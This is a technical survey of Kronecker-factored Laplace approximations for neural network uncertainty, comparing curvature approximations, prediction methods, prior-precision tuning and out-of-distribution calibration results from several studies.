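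*KFAC-expand* drops the terms that pair different positions and treats each position as a separate training example. Earlier work applied KFAC to convolutions and language transformers this way. *KFAC-reduce* averages the activations and sums the output derivatives over the positions, then proceeds as if there were only one position.

The right choice between KFAC-expand and KFAC-reduce depends in principle on the loss. When every position has its own label, as in translation, KFAC-expand is exact for a deep linear network with squared error. When the network combines all positions into one prediction, as in image classification, KFAC-reduce is exact for the same kind of network if it combines them by a scaled sum, such as average pooling. Neither result extends to transformers, because attention mixes the positions.

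Suppose a network uses one weight at two positions, where the activations are 1 and −1, and the loss curvature at the output is 1. If average pooling gives both positions an output derivative of 1, the two effects of changing the weight cancel, so the true curvature is zero. KFAC-reduce gives this value, but KFAC-expand gives 2. In a nonlinear network, the derivatives could instead be 1 and −1. The effects then add up and the true curvature is 4, but KFAC-expand still gives 2. KFAC-reduce still gives zero because the activations average to zero, so a Laplace posterior built on it would leave this weight as uncertain as it was under the prior.

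KFAC-reduce takes considerably less time and memory than KFAC-expand. For a Wide ResNet, an image classifier built from convolutions, a training step on 1,024 images took 0.63 seconds with KFAC-reduce and 1.36 seconds with KFAC-expand. At 2,048 images, KFAC-expand ran out of memory. On a small GPT-2-style language model, KFAC-reduce computed the curvature in 70% of the time KFAC-expand took.

Eschenhagen and colleagues also compared KFAC-expand and KFAC-reduce inside a Laplace approximation, which they used during training to set the strength of weight decay in each layer of a Wide ResNet. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. KFAC-reduce took half as long as KFAC-expand. Its accuracy was lower without data augmentation (86.7% against 88.9%) but higher with it (93.5% against 92.5%). Its test loss, the negative log of the probability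 given to the true label, was clearly worse both without augmentation (0.70 against 0.42) and with it (0.35 against 0.24). The theory for linear networks favours KFAC-reduce for an image classifier with average pooling, yet KFAC-expand gave the better probabilities, so exactness in a linear network is evidently a weak guide to which curvature works best in a Laplace approximation.

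## How does the network predict from this posterior, and how are its settings chosen?

To get class probabilities from a KF-Laplace posterior, one can run either the network itself, at weights drawn from the posterior, or a linear approximation of the network. One also has to choose how wide the posterior should be, mainly by setting the prior precision. These choices can matter more than the details of the curvature. In an experiment by Immer and colleagues, changing only the prediction method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 22% to 81%.

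### Running the network at sampled weights

*Sampled prediction* follows the definition of the posterior predictive average directly. One draws $S$ weight settings $\theta_s$ from the posterior, runs the network at each and averages the probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s).$$

This average often *underfits*, predicting much worse than the MAP network even on the training data. This happens because the posterior has a large variance in the directions that the data barely constrain.

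Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, illustrate the problem with a two-weight network, $f(x)=w_1\max(w_2x,0)$. If training ends at $w_1=w_2=1$, then for any positive input, raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same small amount $t$ leaves the output unchanged to first order. The Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction is therefore zero regardless of the number of training examples, and the Laplace posterior keeps the full prior variance there. But the actual output is $(1+t)(1-t)x=(1-t^2)x$ as long as $w_2$ stays positive. With a prior precision of 1, a move of one standard deviation means $t\approx0.71$, which halves the output. A move of two standard deviations makes the output zero in one direction and reverses its sign in the other.

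A network with more weights than data has many such flat directions. Roy and colleagues added training data to a network of fixed size, which left fewer flat directions, and sampled prediction underfitted less.

KFAC removes the flat direction in the two-weight example because it treats the layers as independent and estimates each weight to be well determined. Other flat directions remain. For example, where the network is confident, the softmax makes the curvature nearly zero and the posterior wide, although a large enough change in the weights would still ruin the prediction.

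The Gaussian can also give substantial probability to weights that have almost none under the true posterior. Immer and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model $5\tanh(wx+b)$ to points whose class changes from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found essentially no posterior probability on negative slopes $w$, but the symmetric Laplace Gaussian extended well into them. Each sample from that region predicts the two classes in reverse.

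### Running a linearised network

*Linearised prediction* keeps the posterior and changes the network. It replaces the outputs with their first-order expansion in the weights,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=f(x,\theta_{\text{MAP}})+J(x)(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}}),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The expansion is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. In the two-weight network, moving along the flat direction now leaves the output for positive inputs unchanged at any distance. Immer and colleagues, who interpret the Gauss-Newton matrix as the curvature of this linearised model, conclude that predictions should come from it too.

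A linear function of a Gaussian variable is itself Gaussian, so there is no need to draw weights. In a two-class problem the network has one output, the *logit*, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. Under linearisation, the logit has the MAP network's output $m=f(x,\theta_{\text{MAP}})$ as its mean and the variance

$$v(x)=J(x)\,S\,J(x)^{\top},$$

where $S$ is now the posterior covariance. The variance is large when the output depends strongly on weights that the data leave uncertain. KFAC makes the layers independent, so $v(x)$ is a sum over layers. If $A$ and $B$ are a layer's factors with the prior included, that layer contributes

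$$\big(a^{\top}A^{-1}a\big)\big(g^{\top}B^{-1}g\big),$$

where $a$ is the vector of activations entering the layer and $g$ holds the derivatives of the logit with respect to the layer's output. Unusual activations therefore add much to the variance only if the logit is also sensitive to what the layer produces.

It remains to average the logistic function over this Gaussian. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, use the *probit approximation*:

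$$p(y=1\mid x,D)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}}\right).$$

The formula works because $\sigma(a)$ is close to $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the average of $\Phi$ over a Gaussian has a closed form. In the earlier one-weight logistic model, the logit at $x=4$ has mean 3.59 and variance $16\times0.327=5.23$. The formula lowers the predicted probability from the MAP value of 0.97 to 0.89, which matches the exact average to two decimals.

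The square root is always positive, so linearised prediction keeps the MAP network's class in every two-class problem, as averaging did in the one-weight model. With more classes, averaging can change the predicted class. Suppose two classes have fixed logits of 1, and a third has a mean logit of 0.9 with a very large variance. The third class gets nearly all the probability in almost half the draws, so its average probability approaches one half, while each of the others gets about a quarter.

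Linearised prediction needs the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. According to Immer and colleagues, a straightforward implementation of this multiplies the computation needed for a sampled prediction by the number of classes.

### KFAC posteriors under both predictions

Immer and colleagues tested both ways of predicting on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They chose the prior precision for each method by its loss on validation data.

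The table lists sampled prediction twice for each data set. The "exact prior" rows come from adding the prior precision to the KFAC curvature exactly, and the "factored prior" rows come from the shortcut of Ritter and colleagues, which introduces extra terms that narrow the posterior. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column gives the probability that an unfamiliar image has a higher predictive entropy than a familiar one. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits for Fashion-MNIST and photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10.

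| Data and prediction | Accuracy | Test loss | Calibration error | Unfamiliar ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MAP | 91.4% | 0.258 | 0.017 | 0.864 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sampled, exact prior | 84.4% | 0.942 | 0.411 | 0.945 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sampled, factored prior | 91.2% | 0.265 | 0.024 | 0.947 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linearised | 92.3% | 0.244 | 0.012 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10, MAP | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
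| CIFAR-10, sampled, exact prior | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| CIFAR-10, sampled, factored prior | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10, linearised | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |

With the exact prior, sampled prediction on CIFAR-10 is not much more accurate than guessing, which gets 10%. The factored prior is a shortcut that distorts the posterior, but it restores almost all of the lost accuracy and so makes sampled prediction usable. Ritter and colleagues used the factored prior with sampled prediction in 2018.

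Tuning the prior precision did not fix the exact version, probably because the same number also set the weight decay during training. A value large enough to narrow the posterior would also have shrunk the trained weights.

The linearised network has the best accuracy and the best separation of unfamiliar images on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, however, its calibration is worse than the MAP network's, and sampled prediction with the factored prior has a lower loss. Immer and colleagues also compared the methods on eight small tabular data sets, using the full covariance instead of KFAC. Linearised prediction had a lower test loss than sampled prediction on all eight, but a lower loss than the MAP network on only three. On a digit-recognition task, the loss was 0.875 for sampled prediction, 0.250 for linearised prediction and 0.094 for the MAP network.

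Roy and colleagues found the same failure with the Gauss-Newton matrix and equal prior precision for every method. On MNIST, sampled prediction classified 15% of test images correctly and linearised prediction 93%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 72% and 86%, but getting meaningful samples required a large prior precision. Roy and colleagues note that this shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost zero, which defeats the purpose of having a posterior.

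### Sampling without the weak directions

Another remedy is to keep the real network and choose the sampled weights more carefully. In the two-weight example, all settings with the same positive product $w_1w_2$ give the same function and lie on a curve. A long straight step from $(1,1)$ leaves that curve, so the output changes.

Roy and colleagues replace the single Gaussian jump with many small random steps. They recompute the Gauss-Newton matrix after each step and move only in directions where it has curvature. This raised accuracy to 98.7% on MNIST and 90.5% on CIFAR-10, higher than linearised prediction achieved on either dataset. However, they doubt that the method suits block-diagonal approximations such as KFAC, which break the exact correspondence between flat directions and directions that leave the network's function unchanged.

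Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, sample only along the few directions of highest curvature and fix the weights in all others. If $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the average training loss along direction $j$, the posterior variance there is

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j+\delta}.$$

Bayes' rule makes $\beta$ proportional to the number of training examples $N$. When $N$ is large, the leading directions therefore have almost no variance, and getting a useful amount of uncertainty requires including many weakly curved directions. Edeling and Coveney remove the factor $N$, so the whole training set counts as much as one average example.

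They tested this on a noisy one-dimensional curve, adding directions until the 90% intervals from sampled prediction contained 90% of held-out points. With 50 training points, the new scaling needed two directions and the standard one needed 31. With 1,000 training points, the new scaling still needed only two, while the standard one needed 43 and its average prediction no longer followed the curve well. Linearising the network corrected the average but left the intervals too narrow. Even with 50 directions, the 95% intervals contained about 40% of the points.

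The wider posterior can make the network's output worse. Edeling and Coveney also applied both scalings to a network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. The trained network produced 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. Sampling its weights along three directions gave 8,732 with the standard scaling but only 4,435 with the new one. Their method also departs from Bayes' rule, since its posterior does not narrow as data accumulate. It uses a low-rank curvature, so the experiments don't establish how a KFAC posterior would behave under the same scaling.

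### Choosing the prior precision

The weight decay used in training already implies a prior precision. Kristiadi and colleagues describe choosing this value again after training, with the weights fixed, as common practice. This separates the uncertainty from the prediction, but it is somewhat inconsistent because the trained weights are no longer the most probable ones under the new prior.

For the same trained network and data, the choice of $\delta$ can determine how uncertain the network appears. Suppose the MAP logit for an unfamiliar input is 4, a confidence of 98%, and the logit has a derivative of 1 along a single direction about which the data give no information. The logit's variance is then $v=1/\delta$. The confidence stays at 98% with $\delta=100$, but falls to 97% with $\delta=1$ and 65% with $\delta=0.01$.

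One way to choose a setting is to try a range of values and keep the one with the lowest loss on validation data. This measures prediction quality directly, but only on inputs similar to the training data. Under linearised prediction, the outputs for these inputs depend mostly on weight directions that the training data also constrain, so the validation loss provides little information about the right variance in other directions. The chosen value also determines the uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs.

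The alternative needs no validation data. The *marginal likelihood* $p(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior, and it depends on $\delta$. The Laplace approximation gives its logarithm as

$$\log p(D\mid\delta)\approx-\tfrac12\Big[\delta\|\theta_{\text{MAP}}\|^2+\sum_i\log\big(1+\lambda_i/\delta\big)\Big]+\text{constant},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of the summed data curvature. With KFAC these are the products $N\alpha_j\beta_i$ of the factors' eigenvalues, which makes the sum easy to compute. Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives

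$$\delta\,\|\theta_{\text{MAP}}\|^2=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\delta}.$$

Each term on the right is near 1 for a direction the data determine and near 0 for one they don't, so the sum is roughly the number of well-determined directions. In the one-weight model, with $\lambda=2.06$ and $w_{\text{MAP}}=0.897$, the solution is $\delta\approx0.87$, close to the value of 1 used in training.

### Early stopping and normalisation layers

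The marginal-likelihood formula assumes that the trained weights minimise the regularised loss. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* that modern training almost never ends at such a minimum. Practitioners usually stop training when the validation score stops improving, so the squared norm in the formula is computed from weights that are not at a minimum.

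More training does not solve this problem. Antorán and colleagues found that the predictions from the ordinary formula and from a corrected version moved further apart as training continued. Their correction relies on the linearised network having a convex loss, with a single minimum that an optimiser can find. They keep the derivatives and the curvature from the trained network, but put the norm of the linear model's own best weights into the formula. Because those weights depend on $\delta$, the method alternates between solving for the weights and updating $\delta$.

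Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They rescale activations to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights before such a layer by a positive number leaves the network's output unchanged. The regularised loss then has no minimum, because shrinking these weights always reduces the penalty without affecting the fit. The scale of the weights when training stops depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

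The arbitrary scale of the normalised weights affects the uncertainty. Doubling these weights quadruples their squared norm, halves the derivatives with respect to them and divides their curvature by four. If they have their own prior precision, maximising the marginal likelihood divides it by four as well, and $v(x)$ stays the same. A precision shared with the rest of the network cannot compensate for the rescaling, so two networks with identical outputs get different error bars. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate precision for each normalised group of weights, which usually means one per layer.

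They tested both recommendations with KFAC on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 23 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. All versions used the same mean outputs, so the test loss differed only because the variances did. With normalisation layers and a single prior precision, the loss was 0.570 when the precision was set by the ordinary formula. Changing only the precision reduced the loss to 0.190 using the linear model's best weights, and to 0.112 using a simplified form of the linear model.

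Using a separate precision for each layer barely changed these numbers. It helped much more in a version of ResNet-50 without normalisation layers, where it reduced the corrected formula's result from 0.249 to 0.193. The scaling argument does not explain this gain because it applies only to normalised weights.

### Different weights for the same function

Many weight settings describe the same function, and a Laplace approximation can assign them different uncertainties. Normalisation is one instance of this problem. The two-weight network computes the same function at $(1,1)$ and at $(0.1,10)$. Suppose hardly any training inputs activate its unit, so that with $\delta=1$ both weights have a variance near 1. For a new input $x=1$ that does activate it, the output variance is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Weight decay favours the balanced setting,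 but the network may not reach it if training stops early.

Kristiadi and colleagues exploit this dependence. They add hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero, which leaves the MAP prediction unchanged but alters the curvature and therefore the Laplace posterior. They then train the free weights of these units to lower the predictive entropy on ordinary data and raise it on a set of outliers. For a network with one output, a diagonal Laplace posterior and linearised prediction, they prove that the extra units cannot reduce the output variance. The method gives much finer control over uncertainty than a single prior precision, but two networks with identical MAP predictions can then have different uncertainties, depending on how their designers trained the extra units.

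### From a small network to a large one

Searching over prior precisions $\delta$ takes a lot of compute for large networks, because each candidate needs its own posterior. Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026), in *σ Transfer*, choose $\delta$ on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one of the same design. Under the usual conventions, this reuse fails because the prior's contribution to the output variance, $J(x)J(x)^{\top}/\delta$, sums squared derivatives over all the weights. That sum can grow without limit as the network gets wider, and the same $\delta$ then produces a different amount of uncertainty.

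Their method starts from the *maximal update parametrization*, which scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate with width so that wide networks train alike. They then divide the prior precision of each block of weights by $t^2$, where the width and layer type determine $t$. This leaves the trained weights and predictions unchanged, and $\delta$ remains the only number to tune. For fully connected ReLU networks, they prove under stated conditions that the prior's contribution to the output variance converges as width grows.

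They tested the transfer from width 128 to width 4,096 on MNIST, with KFAC curvature for the final layer. The best precisions at the two widths differed by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 2.8 under the usual conventions. Using the small network's best precision in the large network raised the large network's test loss by about 0.002, compared with 0.069 under the usual conventions. Without the rescaled prior, the new parametrization did worse than the usual conventions, with a factor of about 27 and a loss increase of 0.165, so the rescaling is essential.

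The savings vary widely. For a full final-layer covariance on MNIST, the search took 1.5 seconds on the small network and 7,560 seconds on the large one. Between language models with one billion and seven billion weights, the median speed-up was only a factor of 2.3. Transfer from very narrow networks can also increase the test loss. On a letter-recognition task, transferring the precision from width 32 to width 128 with the full covariance of all weights raised it by 0.078. The guarantees need further conditions for KFAC, and the KFAC comparison covers only the final layer, so it doesn't show whether one precision would transfer as well for a posterior over every layer.

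## Are its uncertainties better on data nobody has attacked?

In 2018, Ritter and colleagues compared KF-Laplace with a diagonal Laplace approximation and with dropout, which averages many predictions, each made with random units switched off. They reported that KF-Laplace gave better uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data, and they applied it to a state-of-the-art convolutional network to show that it scales.

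Uncertainties can be better in several ways. Average *confidence* on unfamiliar images is the mean probability the network gives to the most likely class. *Separation* is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for a network that cannot tell them apart. Lower confidence does not imply better separation, because a network that halves its confidence on every input will look more cautious about unfamiliar images without being any better at telling them from familiar ones. Calibration needs images with a right answer, so researchers measure it on ordinary or distorted test images.

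### Far from the training data

An ordinary ReLU network becomes certain about almost any input that is large enough. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $t$ grows, the scaled input $tx$ eventually stays in one region, where the logit is $t\,u^{\top}x+b$. The magnitude of this logit usually grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 100%.

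Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this. The slope $u$ depends on the weights, so it is uncertain too, and an uncertain slope makes the logit's standard deviation grow in proportion to $t$, just as its mean does. Let $G$ hold the derivatives of $u$ with respect to the weights, and let $S$ be the posterior covariance. In the probit formula for linearised prediction, the factor $t$ then cancels:

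$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{|u^{\top}x|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,x^{\top}G\,S\,G^{\top}x}}\;\le\;\frac{\|u\|}{s_{\min}(G)\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(S)}} .$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}(S)$ is the smallest posterior variance in any direction, and $s_{\min}(G)$ is the smallest singular value of $G$. Applying the logistic function to the right-hand side gives an upper bound on the confidence infinitely far away. If the network has no bias terms, the confidence stays below its limiting value at every sufficiently large finite distance.

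The theorem assumes two classes, ReLU units and linearised prediction with the probit formula. It does not assume that the Gaussian describes the true posterior. It applies to both KFAC and diagonal covariances, and a Gaussian over the last layer alone gives a similar bound. The result therefore supports having some weight uncertainty, but not Kronecker factoring in particular.

The limit can also be very close to 100%. In the one-weight logistic model with ten training examples, the confidence given by the probit formula levels off at 92% as $x$ grows. With a hundred examples in the same proportion, it levels off at 99.98%. More data narrows the posterior, so $\lambda_{\min}(S)$ falls and the guarantee weakens. Lowering the prior precision brings the limit back down, but Kristiadi and colleagues prove that it also lowers the confidence at every other input, including familiar ones.

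"Far" in this theorem means much further than any image can be. An MNIST image has 784 pixels between 0 and 1, so no two images are more than 28 apart in Euclidean distance. An attack with $\varepsilon=0.25$ moves an image by at most 7. To test the theorem, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by up to 2,000, which puts them about 32,000 from the origin and, as they acknowledge, outside the space of images. The theorem describes the limit as $t$ goes to infinity and gives no bound on the confidence at $x+\eta$ for a small $\eta$. In a later doctoral thesis, Kristiadi treats calibration near the data as a separate problem with its own remedies, such as training the Laplace uncertainty or refining the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution.

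### Unfamiliar photographs and scaled noise

Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with more than two classes, which the theorem doesn't cover. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and an 18-layer residual network for the other data sets. They averaged over 20 sampled networks for the diagonal and Kronecker-factored posteriors, which include all layers. The table gives the separation in percent.

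| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | MAP | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | KF-Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 89.2 | 92.0 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST | Clothing | 97.4 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.8 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 91.9 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| House numbers | Scenes | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
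| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.8 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 81.0 | 82.6 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| MNIST | Noise × 2,000 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 53.7 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 10.9 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 87.6 |

The MAP network is more confident about the scaled noise than about real images. KF-Laplace largely corrects this, but the last-layer version fails on MNIST, where its average confidence on the noise is still 99.9%. The comparison favours the Laplace methods somewhat, because the prior precision was chosen partly by how uncertain it made the network about unscaled noise.

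On real images the gains are small. KF-Laplace separates the two datasets better than the MAP network in seven of the eight pairs, but by at most 2.1 percentage points. It does no better overall than the diagonal version, which it beats in four pairs, loses to in three and ties in one. Average confidence makes the gains look much larger. When a CIFAR-10 network is tested on house numbers, KF-Laplace lowers average confidence from 62.5% to 43.0%, yet the separation falls from 95.8% to 94.8%. Confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images also fell, from 97.1% to 86.5%, so much of the drop was not specific to unfamiliar images.

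KF-Laplace was also slow. Computing the posterior for CIFAR-10 took 78 seconds. Predicting the test set took 151 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the MAP network. The last-layer version took 23 seconds for the posterior and 1.7 seconds for the predictions. It also separated real images better than KF-Laplace in five of the eight pairs.

### Deep ensembles and other rivals in 2021

A year later, Daxberger and colleagues compared Laplace approximations with the main alternatives of the time. A *deep ensemble* trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Variational Bayes learns a distribution over the weights during training. Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the reference sampling method with less computation, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through.

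Their default Laplace approximation uses KFAC curvature for the last layer only. A second version replaces KFAC with that layer's full empirical Fisher matrix, which they had found worked best on shifted data. The table gives percentages averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images.

| Method | Confidence, MNIST | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | Separation, MNIST | Separation, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
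| MAP | 75.0 | 76.1 | 96.5 | 92.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.7 | 65.4 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| Variational Bayes | 73.2 | 58.8 | 95.8 | 88.7 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 69.2 | 69.4 | 96.1 | 90.6 |
| SWAG | 75.8 | 68.1 | 96.5 | 91.3 |
| Laplace, last-layer KFAC | 67.5 | 69.0 | 96.2 | 92.2 |
| Laplace, last-layer empirical Fisher | 56.1 | 55.7 | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Both Laplace versions lower the confidence on unfamiliar images, the second by about 20 points. But neither version's confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images more than 0.3 points better or worse than the MAP network's. Only the deep ensemble clearly improves this separation on both data sets. The default Laplace approximation would therefore barely help a designer who wants to reject unfamiliar inputs by a confidence threshold, because how well a threshold can separate the images depends only on how confidence ranks them.

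The method did well on calibration. On ordinary test images, last-layer KFAC had the lowest calibration error of all the methods and kept the MAP network's accuracy. On rotated digits and artificially corrupted photographs, every Bayesian method did markedly better than the MAP network. The empirical Fisher version did best on these images, but its calibration on ordinary images was slightly worse.

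Daxberger and colleagues then tested five data sets with real-world shifts, such as tumour images from new hospitals and satellite images from new regions and years. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the MAP network and about as well calibrated as deep ensembles. But temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number fitted on validation data, did about as well. Most of the benefit on moderately shifted data may therefore come from a general reduction in confidence, which doesn't require a posterior. Temperature scaling does fail on the scaled noise, where the temperature-scaled network was still almost certain in the 2020 experiments.

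The strongest argument for Laplace in 2021 was its speed. Deep ensembles, variational Bayes and Monte Carlo took between two and five times as long as the MAP network. SWAG took almost twice as long to train and more than ten times as long to predict. Last-layer Laplace added negligible time to both training and prediction. These timings don't apply directly to the posterior over all layers that Ritter and colleagues proposed. Daxberger and colleagues advise against that version for networks that are already trained, because it tends to underfit.

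### What does the factoring cost?

The same study found that richer covariance structures generally gave better results and that diagonal approximations were significantly worse than KFAC. The empirical Fisher did better on unfamiliar data, and the Gauss-Newton matrix did better on familiar data. This fits the earlier logistic example, where the empirical Fisher gives a wider posterior and therefore less confident predictions everywhere.

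In *Addressing the Inconsistency in Bayesian Deep Learning via Generalized Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) fitted a network with two layers of seven units to 100 noisy points on a cubic curve and compared the width of its uncertainty under four curvature approximations. KFAC generally gave the least uncertainty, followed in increasing order by the diagonal version, eigenvalue-corrected KFAC and the full block for each layer. They suggest that coarser approximations concentrate the posterior, but they didn't test this, and it doesn't explain why KFAC gave less uncertainty than the cruder diagonal version.

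They trace the small variance to KFAC's very large curvature values. In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the norm of the last layer's KFAC matrix was about 1.1 billion, far above that of the diagonal and eigenvalue-corrected versions. KFAC averages activations and output curvatures separately, which can overestimate the curvature because large activations often go with confident predictions, which have little curvature. Suppose a layer with a single weight has one example with activation 3 and output curvature 0.01, and another with activation 1 and output curvature 0.25. The true curvature is $9\times0.01+1\times0.25=0.34$. KFAC multiplies the averages and gets $2\times5\times0.13=1.3$, nearly four times as much. With a prior precision of 1, this overestimate reduces the variance from 0.75 to 0.43. It is unclear whether this effect explains a norm of a billion, and a scaling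 error in the software could also produce one.

Chen and colleagues also multiplied the data curvature by a constant. Raising the constant narrowed the posterior and improved accuracy and confidence on familiar images. A small constant worked better on unfamiliar images (Japanese characters for the MNIST network and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network) because it left the predictions more uncertain. No single value was best for both kinds of image, and the best value depended heavily on the curvature approximation.

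KFAC does not always give the least uncertainty. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Deng, Zhou and Zhu, 2022) reports the opposite problem in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The network in this table has 56 layers, and all the Laplace methods use linearised prediction.

| Method | Accuracy | Test loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 94.4% | 0.252 | 0.037 |
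| All layers, KFAC | 89.8% | 1.174 | 0.579 |
| All layers, diagonal | 92.9% | 0.843 | 0.480 |
| Last layer, KFAC | 94.4% | 0.202 | 0.024 |
| Last layer, full covariance | 94.4% | 0.213 | 0.022 |
| ELLA | 94.4% | 0.187 | 0.007 |

The network was 89.8% accurate, but its calibration error was 0.579 because it was severely underconfident, with an average confidence of only about a third. The problem grew with depth, and the same method had a loss of 0.852 in a 20-layer network. On a small one-dimensional regression task, however, KFAC came close to the exact linearised posterior.

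Deng and colleagues say the reasons for the failure are unclear. One possible cause is the prior precision, which they tuned for each of these baselines. Antorán and colleagues had found that the ordinary marginal-likelihood formula can set it badly in such networks. If that is the cause, the poor results are due more to the width of the prior than to the Kronecker factoring. In the last layer, where KFAC can be compared with the full covariance, it made hardly any difference. In a deep network, it is hard to isolate the harm done by the factoring because the prior precision can hide it or make it much worse.

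### A faster route to the linearised posterior

ELLA, the method in the last row of the table, avoids Kronecker factoring. Linearised prediction only needs the covariance of the outputs, $J(x)\,S\,J(x)^{\top}$, so there is no need to store a covariance for all the weights. ELLA chooses $K$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ in the space of weights and records how strongly the outputs respond to each, $\varphi(x)=[J(x)v_1,\dots,J(x)v_K]$. It then approximates the output covariance by

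$$\varphi(x)\Big[\sum_n\varphi(x_n)^{\top}\Lambda_n\,\varphi(x_n)+\delta I\Big]^{-1}\varphi(x)^{\top}.$$

The matrix in brackets has only $K\times K$ entries. Deng and colleagues find the directions by drawing 2,000 pairs of a training image and an output, computing the gradient of each output with respect to the weights, and keeping the 20 leading directions among these gradients. Forward-mode differentiation, which computes a derivative during the ordinary forward pass, gives each $J(x)v_k$ without forming $J(x)$. A prediction takes 20 such passes, and the method stores 20 vectors, each with one entry per weight.

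This made ELLA substantially faster than the Laplace methods that cover all layers. It also ran on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, where the standard Laplace software ran out of memory or took far too long. ELLA lowered the calibration error of a 50-layer residual network from 0.037 to 0.018 and its test loss from 0.962 to 0.948. For a vision transformer, the calibration error fell from 0.039 to 0.022. The study did not compare ELLA with a deep ensemble, so it doesn't update the ranking from 2021.

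As Deng and colleagues added more training images to the curvature sum, the test loss fell at first, then rose because the posterior became too narrow. They recommend stopping the sum when the validation loss starts to rise. Nothing in Bayes' rule justifies ignoring training data, so stopping early is another way of setting the posterior's width by hand.

ELLA also assigns no variance to weight changes outside its 20 directions. The bound on its error therefore includes the prior variance $1/\delta$ as a separate term, which does not shrink however many gradients one samples. The leading directions may be enough for familiar images, but an unfamiliar image can depend on weights that the training images hardly used. ELLA may then report much less uncertainty than the exact linearised posterior would.

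### Recovering the discarded variance

*Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) addresses this kind of loss. The Lanczos algorithm approximates a large matrix using only its products with vectors, so it never has to store the matrix. After $m$ steps, it describes the posterior precision well within $m$ directions. Inverting only that part gives every other direction zero variance, although those directions tend to have the lowest precision and therefore the highest variance.

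Suppose a model has three independent directions with precisions 100, 4 and 1, and so variances 0.01, 0.25 and 1. An approximation that keeps only the first direction has a total variance of 0.01 instead of 1.26. Fifen and colleagues estimate the missing total and spread it evenly over the other two directions, which here gives each 0.625. This corrects the total, but the second direction's variance is now too high and the third's too low. Their full method also corrects for the interaction between the explored and unexplored directions, which is zero in this example.

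Spreading the variance evenly is exact only if all the unexplored directions, except one that the method treats separately, have the same precision. The error bound grows with the spread of their precisions. This restriction may be mild in a network with many more weights than the data can determine, because most of the unexplored directions then have a precision close to $\delta$. On a small Fashion-MNIST network with 11,878 weights, where the exact Laplace posterior can be computed, the corrected version matched the exact posterior's test loss and calibration error to within statistical error. The method was also applied to a CIFAR-10 network with about 673,000 weights.

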